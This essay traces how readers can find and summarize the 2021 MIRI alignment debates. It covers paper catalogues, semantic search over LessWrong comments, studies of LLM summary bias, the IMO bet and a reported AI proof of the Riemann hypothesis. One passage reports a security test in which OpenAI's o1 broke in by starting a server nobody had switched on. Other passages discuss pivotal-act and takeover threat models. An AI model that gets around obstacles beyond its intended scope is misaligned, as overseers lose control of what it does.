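Given one alignment paper and one that alignment papers merely cite, the team's classifier scores the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. It picked out another 4,621 papers from arXiv's AI section, more than six times as many as the team had gathered by hand. If all of those belong in the catalogue, the Alignment Forum's share of it falls from 35% to 20%.

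This method gives a good overview of what people write about, but it can't locate an argument inside a debate. MIRI's logs begin with a preface, so the first few paragraphs reveal little about the several hours of conversation that follow. Ngo's question about an AI that proves theorems would have had no effect on where the method placed his log. The catalogue also seems to leave out comments, since Kirchner and colleagues write that they extracted "all posts" from the forums and don't mention replies.

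The volunteers behind AISafety.info now maintain a successor, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*. Its documentation lists "selected posts" from the forums, and each entry has a title, authors, text, link and date, but no field for replies. In 2026, someone working on the dataset said that it still didn't collect comments, which they called "a major todo", and that the public copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face was out of date.

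AISafety.info's chatbot also relies on a collection of this kind. According to *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it searches curated articles and blog posts for passages relevant to a question, has a language model summarize them, and shows the summary with links. AISafety.info warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and advises readers to check the links. The chatbot also could not find Soares's estimate in a collection without comments.

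That comment about the dataset was a reply to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026), which announced a newer catalogue. Its author, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety, started with about 350 papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude then read, summarized and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. The database has since grown to almost 4,000 papers. It is useful for finding a technique or a dataset, but it has few forum posts and no threads because the search followed citations between papers. When a commenter pointed out how much good work is on LessWrong, the author agreed and began trying to add it.

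### Searching comments by meaning

The comments are easy to obtain, but finding the right one is hard. *lesswrong 260509*, a copy of LessWrong made for researchers in 2026, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, about 20 per post, and preserves which comment replies to which.

Two independent developers have built search engines that compare meanings instead of matching words. This should help when people discuss the same idea under different names. Both engines turn texts into embeddings, as Kirchner and colleagues did, and look for those closest to the embedding of the reader's text.

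*I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes a tool meant to help newcomers see how a new post relates to earlier discussions. It covers about 372,000 documents, including 289,721 LessWrong comments, 36,220 LessWrong posts and 40,289 posts from Substack newsletters. You give it a link to a post and it returns the 100 most similar documents.

It includes only comments with at least 5 karma, probably about a third of the total. That excludes a lot of jokes and thank-yous, but also good replies posted too late to get many votes. The public version doesn't accept questions such as "How hard is it to choose the right goal?", so a reader has to start from a similar post.

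A relevant passage in a long document is also hard to find, because the engine divides each document into pieces of about 360 tokens and averages their embeddings. The MIRI logs and essays average about 12,000 words, or roughly 45 pieces, so a passage that fits in one piece contributes only about 2% of the averaged embedding. A log with one excellent passage on theorem-proving may therefore rank below a mediocre post that is entirely about theorem-proving. Most comments fit in a single piece and don't have this problem, but a reply such as "That only works if the grader is honest" means little without the comment above it.

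*Semantic search over every LessWrong post* introduced the other engine, which accepts any text, including a question or a draft, and adds new posts every few hours. When the developer pasted in the text of this announcement, the top result was the announcement of the earlier engine. The newer engine searches only posts. The earlier one covers comments, but readers can't yet search comments by asking a question.

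Cost shouldn't prevent someone from combining them for long. The developer of the engine that covers comments already has a private version that accepts questions, but considered it too expensive to offer to everyone. The other developer pays 26 cents per million searches. Searching comments would require a larger index, but each search would still cost very little. The developer of the comment engine hopes LessWrong will make this kind of search a core feature.

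LessWrong now publishes instructions that let an AI agent search the site, open a post as plain text, list its comments by score or date, and fetch a single comment. An agent can also help with a draft if the draft's author allows it. By default, the instructions tell the agent to check whether the draft represents its sources accurately and whether it overlooks important existing arguments. The second check still depends on whether the agent can find an argument made in an old comment.

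### Summarizing a thread branch by branch

Before language models could write good summaries, researchers looked for ways to divide the work of summarizing threads among readers. *Wikum* (Zhang, Verou and Karger, 2017) describes a tool for doing this. One reader summarizes a small group of replies, someone else combines several of these summaries into a shorter one, and so on until there is a short summary of the whole thread. Later readers start with that summary and can open any summary to see the text it was based on, down to the original comments.

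Zhang and colleagues tested this with 20 people and three discussions: comments on an *Atlantic* article about women and careers, a university department's debate about a political event, and a Reddit thread about a scientific discovery. Each discussion had about 7,400 words and between 67 and 104 comments. Three groups each summarized one discussion in Wikum and another in a shared Google Doc. Group members took 20-minute turns, aiming to summarize the whole discussion in 250 words.

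Every group finished in Wikum, two after 120 minutes of work and one after 160. No group had finished its Google Doc by then. Wikum users shortened the text by an average of 51.9 words a minute, compared with 36.3 in Google Docs. People using Google Docs were reluctant to change what others had written, and 12 of the 20 simply added to the end of a growing summary.

At the Wikum rate, condensing the 171,000 words of the MIRI logs and essays would take about 55 hours, or less than three hours each for 20 volunteers. It would probably take longer, since the logs are more technical than comments on a magazine article. Even so, that is little work compared with the time hundreds of readers would otherwise spend on the full text.

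The evidence that such summaries help readers is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 other people ten minutes with a discussion, then showed them 12 points, six of them from the discussion, and asked which had come up.

| What people read | Real points they recognized | Points they chose that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion with Wikum summaries | 67% | 90% |
| Google Doc with summaries | 63% | 88% |
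| Google Doc without summaries | 58% | 81% |

The differences were too small to be statistically significant with so few people. The test also covered only whether someone had made a point, so a reader who attributed every point to the wrong person could have scored perfectly.

Some participants found it harder to summarize comments they disagreed with, and one admitted that some of their own summaries were "a little snarky". Another, unsure of the physics in the Reddit thread, quoted and cited heavily so that readers could check the original. Several readers opened the comments under a summary because they didn't trust it.

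Researchers later developed the tool into Wikum+, which lets people switch between arguing and summarizing. *A System for Interleaving Discussion and Summarization in Online Collaboration* describes tests in which groups of six used it to write proposals. As with Ngo's similar running summaries in 2021, the people being summarized are still there to object.

### How accurately do language models summarize?

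Language models can now summarize a thread in a minute, a task that took the Wikum groups two hours. The most relevant tests of the models' accuracy used scientific articles and parliamentary debates.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a result sound broader than the original does:

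- It drops a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment reduced pain" becomes "the treatment reduces pain".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked ChatGPT-4o for summaries, 65 contained one, so they recorded an excess of 45 percentage points. Across the different prompts, the excess was 45 to 60 points for ChatGPT-4o, 26 to 67 for DeepSeek and 69 to 73 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Claude models did best, with between −1 and 20. (A negative number means that the summaries were slightly more cautious than the originals.)

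Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies didn't help, and the number of its medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that, compared with summaries experts had written for a medical journal's digest, the models' summaries of full medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

These percentages don't measure how often the summaries were false, because Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader conclusions were justified. A treatment that reduced pain in a good trial probably does reduce pain. But changing the tense from "reduced" to "reduces" resembles changing "Eliezer replied that" to "Eliezer thinks", which Yudkowsky had asked summarizers not to do. A model that often makes the first change may well make the second too.

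Parliamentary debates, unlike scientific articles, have speakers who disagree with each other. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize European Parliament debates to test how well the summaries represented each speaker. Ordinary measures of summary quality don't show this, because they compare the overall wording or meaning of the summary with that of the source. A summary can score well even if it says that a speaker supported a proposal the speaker opposed. Cunningham and colleagues instead extracted what the summary said about each speaker and checked it against that person's speeches.

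All five models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. They also represented people less faithfully when those people spoke a language other than English. They represented left-of-center parties better than others, mainly because they included more of what those parties said. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not change these biases.

Breaking up the task did help with speaking order. The model first summarized each speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then combined the results. This resembles Wikum, with a model doing the work of the volunteers. Summarizing in stages didn't remove the differences between parties or languages, and it may not suit every kind of text. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved summaries of scientific papers but made others worse. A speech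 in parliament usually contains a complete position, but a message in a MIRI log may be half a sentence, so someone would first have to group the messages.

AI companies have released much more capable models since these tests. Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, and current models may do much better. But Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, so someone needs to repeat the test to find out whether more capable models still have this problem.

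### What could go wrong with a debate?

A summary of an alignment debate can seriously mislead a newcomer in at least three ways. Researchers have directly measured only one of them, and not on alignment debates.

| Failure | What it might look like | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| A view goes to the wrong speaker | Quoting Ngo's paraphrase of Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky's own words | Yes, in parliamentary debates |
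| A hypothetical becomes a belief | Reporting that Yudkowsky wants an AI to melt every GPU | Not directly |
| A later correction disappears | Presenting Ngo's 2018 essay on rationality without the comment he now recommends instead | Not directly |

Summaries of conversations attribute statements to the wrong speaker often enough that researchers have named the error. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a system for classifying errors in these summaries, lists "speaker misattribution" along with changed meanings and missed turns, and expert annotators looked for these errors. In recorded meetings, the error may occur before the summary is written, because software has to work out who is speaking. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that summarizes each speaker in one sentence so that participants can notice and correct a wrong label.

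Forum threads and chat logs avoid that problem because every message has a name on it. But people in a debate often quote and paraphrase each other, so a model that drew on Ngo's summaries could attribute to Yudkowsky a sentence he had rejected.

A summary seems just as likely to present a hypothetical as someone's belief, though no published test seems to measure this error in debates. Alignment researchers often argue using imaginary cases, such as robots that fetch coffee, time machines that make paperclips, and aliens who want a proof. The sentence that marks a case as a thought experiment may come long before the part a summary quotes. Yudkowsky used melting every GPU only as a stand-in, so a summary that omits this attributes to him a plan he didn't propose. Models that drop qualifications when summarizing medical abstracts could plausibly drop this one too, but a test on abstracts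 can't show how often that happens in debates.

A correction missing from a summary may be the hardest error for a reader to notice, because everything in the summary can still be an accurate report of what someone said. *DIAL-SUMMER* would probably classify this error as a missed turn. But a turn in which someone says "I now think I was wrong" matters far more than most, and a test that only counts missed turns would give it the same weight as any other. The tendency to neglect the middle of a text is a concern because people often change their minds halfway through a thread and then keep talking.

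Sometimes the correction is in a different thread. A perfect summary of the thread under Barnett's post would still leave out his later exchange with Yudkowsky under the 2007 essay. A better summarizer would not fix this without better search.

A researcher could test for these errors without much difficulty by asking the participants in twenty threads to list their final positions and counting how many an AI summary gets right. Shah's emails with Ngo and Yudkowsky are a small example of the corrections that participants make, and the researcher could also check whether a model repeats the mistakes in Shah's draft.

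### Asking an AI to read the thread

Forum users have started trying this informally. During a 2026 dispute about moderation on LessWrong, one participant gave the thread to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked how the head of the site's team would answer a question with several numbered options. The model chose option 1 or 4, with reasoning the participant found plausible. The real answer was closer to option 2, which the participant learned only because the head of the team was there to give it. Predicting someone's answer is harder than summarizing what they have written, and one wrong guess is weak evidence, but it shows why a plausible explanation isn't enough.

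The same participant also used a language model to check whether anyone in the discussion had answered an earlier question. This task suits an AI better because the model can link to any answer it finds, and the reader can check it in seconds. A report that there is no answer is harder to verify, and its reliability depends on whether the model was given every reply.

Another participant suggested using a stronger model, Claude Fable, and also giving it the site's earlier posts and comments on moderation. Others worried that the model would miss large parts of the discussion without anyone noticing. One explained that, by default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes a web page to a smaller model that summarizes it with strict limits on quotation, and the larger model receives only that summary. A user who asks for a careful reading of a thread may therefore get a summary of a summary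 and not know that anything is missing.

A reader can get around this by having the agent download the full text through the interface LessWrong provides. A browser script for LessWrong and the EA Forum can also load the missing comments around a reply and send the thread to Google's AI Studio. Both workarounds require the reader to know that the default text may be incomplete, which a newcomer is less likely to know than someone who has spent years on the site.

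The reader who wanted Soares's estimate can currently get it most reliably, probably, by finding Barnett's post, giving an AI the full thread, and asking for the exact words and a link to the comment. This takes a few minutes and is easy to check. It works because the reader already knows whose opinion they want and where the discussion took place.

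## Have later texts replaced the transcripts?

A reader who doesn't want to search the logs can start with texts the debaters wrote themselves. In June 2022, about three months after MIRI published the last log, Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives about 40 numbered reasons to expect disaster. Christiano answered two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, along with a website that answers common questions about each chapter.

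A person can read both posts in an evening and the book in a weekend. But two of these three texts are Yudkowsky's, and neither Ngo nor Shah wrote an equivalent. Ngo co-wrote a paper on alignment in 2022, but it explains why people should worry about trained AIs and leaves out most of his case against Yudkowsky.

### Where four of the arguments went

| Argument in the logs | *AGI Ruin* (2022) | The book (2025) | Reply you still need the logs for |
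|---|---|---|---|
| Someone must use an early AGI to stop all the others | Kept, with burning GPUs as the example | Gives way to an international ban | Ngo's plan for monitored cooperation; Shulman on the chip supply chain |
| An AI that is good enough at hard problems will also be good at taking over | Kept, with the red and blue cars | Training an AI to succeed teaches it to pursue goals stubbornly | Ngo's case for AI that understands a lot but isn't agentic |
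| Skill generalizes further than good behavior | Kept, in a few sentences | Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, and they invented artificial sweeteners | Shah's reversal of the car comparison |
| Takeoff will be hard | One short item on sudden gains | The main argument doesn't depend on it | Christiano's forecasts, and the attempts to find a bet |

The first argument changed the most. The book calls for a treaty under which inspectors would monitor anyone with more than a handful of the most advanced chips. Ngo suggested several plans in September 2021, one of them similar to this, and Yudkowsky told him that countries would never accept monitoring strict enough to work. Yudkowsky may not have changed his mind, since people can campaign for a treaty they think is unlikely. But readers of the book won't learn that he once dismissed a similar plan, or that Shulman had given him a reason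 to think controlling chips was feasible.

Christiano's post addresses pivotal acts better than anything his side said in the logs. Ngo had objected to the idea but agreed to work with it. Christiano rejects it and argues that well-behaved AIs can instead lower the risk through many separate contributions, such as doing alignment research and demonstrating the danger convincingly, none of which has to be decisive.

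Christiano also has a new reply to the comparison with evolution. He thinks animal breeding is a closer match for training an AI, because breeders choose which traits to select. He thinks people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would probably have both traits, at least within the range of situations people face now. Yudkowsky could answer that the dangerous situations are outside that range.

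The book's evidence for the second argument is also better than what Yudkowsky had in 2021, when his examples were people, cats and an imaginary time machine. It describes a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a server that, by mistake, nobody had switched on. The model found another way in and started the server itself. This example is more relevant than facts about people who want money, because it shows a trained AI getting around an obstacle its designers hadn't foreseen. The test doesn't answer Ngo's question, which was whether AI can end the danger before it becomes that persistent in everything it does.

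Both 2022 posts drew hundreds of comments on LessWrong, so part of the original problem returned within weeks. Christiano's post made this worse by listing more than twenty disagreements, most of them without supporting arguments. Readers who want his reasons have to look in the replies, his older essays or the logs. *AGI Ruin* was easier to answer point by point than a chat log because its items were numbered. That August, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published her alignment team's opinions on each item, so readers could see which ones the team disputed.

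### The case for the raw record

MIRI left the logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw" to give people a fairly unfiltered snapshot of the debates. MIRI doesn't explain why a snapshot is worth having, but the logs contain some good examples of why it is.

In September 2021 Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea improved AI more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano guessed that even its gain had not been that large, then looked at the original paper. Its figures suggested a gain of about tenfold for English-to-French translation and about a hundredfold for English-to-German. He wrote "so I guess lesson learned" and agreed that the paper was evidence against his view, but he still predicted that later gains would be smaller. An essayist would have checked the paper first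 and adjusted the claim, so readers would not have known that the evidence had surprised him.

The logs also preserve forecasts too casual for an essay. In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano some quick questions about 2024. Christiano warned that he was answering without much thought, and gave Tesla a one in three chance of having fully self-driving cars by then. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. Neither happened, as he had expected.

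Christiano saw the record as something to check later. When he and Yudkowsky were struggling to find a bet, he suggested they describe what they expected over the next five years so that they could "get more of a vibe looking back". Those five years ended in September 2026.

### The Olympiad bet

They did eventually find one clear disagreement. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which the world's best high school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and early the next year Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms:

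- The AI had to reach a gold-medal score at the IMO in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025.
- Its developers had to build it before that year's contest, and it had to keep to the time limits.
- Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano treated this as 16%.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. To avoid later arguments about which problem that was, he defined it as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it would be problem 3.

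Christiano measured the stakes in "bits" rather than money, where one bit means that one forecaster's credibility doubles relative to the other's. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had (16 / 8 = 2), so he would gain one bit if an AI won gold. Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit if no AI did, because he had given that outcome only slightly more probability than Yudkowsky had (92 / 84 ≈ 1.1).

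Commenters argued about whether even one bit was too much. One thought a win should raise Yudkowsky's standing by about 5%, because each man had spent only a few hours on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to double Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental language model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a statement that OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. The original challenge had required proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and OpenAI's were in ordinary English. But a trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market that a reader had set up for the bet, reported that Christiano would concede either way. The market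 resolved to "yes", and a commenter under Christiano's post wrote that Christiano had confirmed it.

Christiano was right about the hardest problem, but only because of his rule for choosing it. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But his rule made problem 3 the hardest that year, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. It also took up to three days to produce some of its answers. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, and neither company's model solved it.

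### What the bet says about takeoff

MIRI told its newsletter readers that the bet reflected different views about how continuous and predictable AI progress is, but Christiano had written that it would reveal little about continuity. He expected smooth progress in crowded fields, and few people had worked on proving theorems by computer, so there was no trend to extend. He and Yudkowsky also favored similar methods for proving theorems. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

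He said a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. That moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he was treating a medal as about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. To be consistent, he would have had to lower his estimate if no AI won, but only to about 28%, because he didn't expect a medal. He added that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened. By his own rule, his estimate should therefore have ended up between 30% and 50%, but the comment about his concession doesn't include an updated estimate.

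*We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives reasons to make the update small. It argues that the 2025 problems were a poor test. An American coach rates the difficulty of every Olympiad problem, and the five that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, which the coach calls "brutal". Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, so solving five easier ones mostly showed that the models had become more reliable. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 has had five problems rated 25 or below.

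Christiano had anticipated this. He wrote in the comments that an AI would get four attempts and that one of those years might well be easy, so he gave a gold medal a probability of 8% and solving the hardest problem 4%. A commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest thought the gap should be even wider, because software could solve most of the geometry and some of the algebra by brute force.

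Yudkowsky won the bet partly because of a kind of system that he had underrated. That juror expected the AI to rely heavily on special-purpose solvers, but OpenAI said that its model wasn't built for the Olympiad and used only general techniques. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, three people at OpenAI started the project a few months before the contest. Such a big jump by a tiny team resembles Yudkowsky's picture of progress, but the team was building on a large company's language models, and in 2021 he had doubted that scaling up such models would lead to AGI.

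Yudkowsky's 16% wasn't unusual either. One commenter thought most deep learning researchers would give a higher probability, and Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet. If the commenter was right, the result shows that Christiano was too skeptical about AI and mathematics, but it is weak evidence that Yudkowsky saw something the field had missed.

They settled on this question because Yudkowsky's expectations are hard to bet on. He had suggested several events he thought more likely if Christiano was right, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano didn't expect that to happen before the dangerous period either. When they discussed betting on economic growth, Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. After the Olympiad result, one reader said that they had "lost track of what the actual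 generating models of this disagreement were".

### Mathematics without catastrophe

An AI has now made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, which Ngo asked about in the first log. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day.

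In 2021 four people had said something about this kind of event.

| Who | What they said in 2021 | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, and at much else, before it was generally intelligent | Right so far about the mathematics |
| Yudkowsky | "Pretty fine" with an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends; chance of 40% to 65% | It happened, and he had allowed for it |
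| Christiano | One in three that the proof would come before the world economy grew by 7% a year for a sustained period | It happened, with growth nowhere near 7% |
| Soares | "Good" theorem-proving would be almost AGI | No date, so nobody can score it yet |

Yudkowsky's range depended on how long AGI took, and the lower figure assumed it was only about five years away. He never gave a number for Christiano's exact question, but if it would have been similar, he earns between a quarter of a bit and one bit. Neither treated it as a bet. Yudkowsky had asked whether Christiano would at least agree that a proof before any big AI-driven growth would fit Yudkowsky's view of the world better. Christiano declined because he thought there would be plenty of time for a proof before growth reached 7%.

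Soares made the boldest claim. In a passage reproduced with *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that good versions of theorem-proving and programming would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". This will look prescient if AGI arrives in the next year or two, but if AI goes on proving theorems for a decade without becoming generally intelligent, he was wrong and Ngo was right.

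The proof doesn't settle Ngo's dispute with Yudkowsky. Ngo had imagined an AI trained only to prove theorems, with no goals in the real world. Claude is a general-purpose model that companies also use to write software and carry out long tasks, so its success doesn't show that mathematical ability can exist on its own. Yudkowsky had also conceded early on that a fairly shallow system might prove a famous conjecture.

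The logs are most useful for comparing what Yudkowsky said then with what he says now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his reaction to the proof in full. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said it had been named in advance over three decades. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he said unfortunately includes improving AI. He wrote that with earlier results, you could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

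In September 2021 he raised that same possibility about the Riemann hypothesis. He told Christiano that it might "prove to be unfairly targetable for current ML techniques" long before AGI, and that it might have little to do with the AI that ends the world. He hoped to gain credibility from such a proof while there was still "a year or two left on the timeline". So he saw a proof as a possible early sign, but not a clear alarm. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, and he called a proof a dangerous threshold in a later tweet, before anyone had found one. But a reader with only his 2026 statement would think his view had always been this definite.

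### Who is ahead on takeoff?

When Peter Barnett listened to the whole series in 2025, he thought it was unclear whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was more right, especially about the economy. He expected more evidence within a year or two. The evidence that has arrived since is mixed.

Yudkowsky had said that the future is hard to predict and that trends break, and the Riemann proof supports him. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium problem (a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis) by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The economy also looks more like Yudkowsky's picture, in which AI does astonishing things while growth stays ordinary.

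Christiano can point out that AI reached the Riemann proof in steps, each larger than the last. A language model settled a moderately famous problem of Paul Erdős's in May 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and it released 706 further results in October. Christiano had also said that one sign of the world Yudkowsky expected would be AI that could replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small, but investment in AI is now enormous.

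But Yudkowsky had already answered the point about forerunners in his first comments on takeoff. He wrote that however sudden the change, there will be "some way to look over the development history, and nod wisely". Progress from Erdős to Riemann in six months could be called gradual because it went through intermediate steps, or abrupt because it took so little time. Christiano's test avoids this ambiguity by asking whether the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. Neither doubling has happened, so the test has no result yet.

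People have also begun to argue about what the proof means for safety. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that powerful AI is probably close but sees no reason to be more pessimistic. Snider argues that it was lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, which is similar to what Ngo had hoped for. Snider adds that the "sharp left turn" hasn't happened. Soares uses this term for the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly generalize very far but its good behavior doesn't.

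The first point is reasonable, but this kind of luck may not last, since Snider says the companies are also training AIs to act independently. The second is weaker because Yudkowsky expected good behavior to fail only once an AI was strong enough for a pivotal act, so both he and Shah would have predicted Claude's good behavior today.

### Do researchers still debate at length in public?

Nobody seems to have repeated the MIRI project, in which several pairs of opponents argued for months and published nearly everything. LessWrong's dialogue feature has produced shorter exchanges. In one from November 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed when AI would be able to do almost all remote jobs. Their median estimates were about 13, 4 and 40 years. Unlike the MIRI logs, the dialogue began with those numbers, so readers knew from the start what the argument was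 about.

Other debates are now spoken. On November 27, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, with Erdil among the speakers. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. In 2023 his median was 40 years away, or about 2063. The two questions aren't identical, but his estimate seems to have become around two decades earlier in three years. Both conversations are public, so readers can check the comparison.

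The first arguments about the Riemann proof, however, took place mainly on social media. Snider's post reproduces Yudkowsky's tweets, and one by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, as screenshots, so a search for Yudkowsky's words won't find them there.
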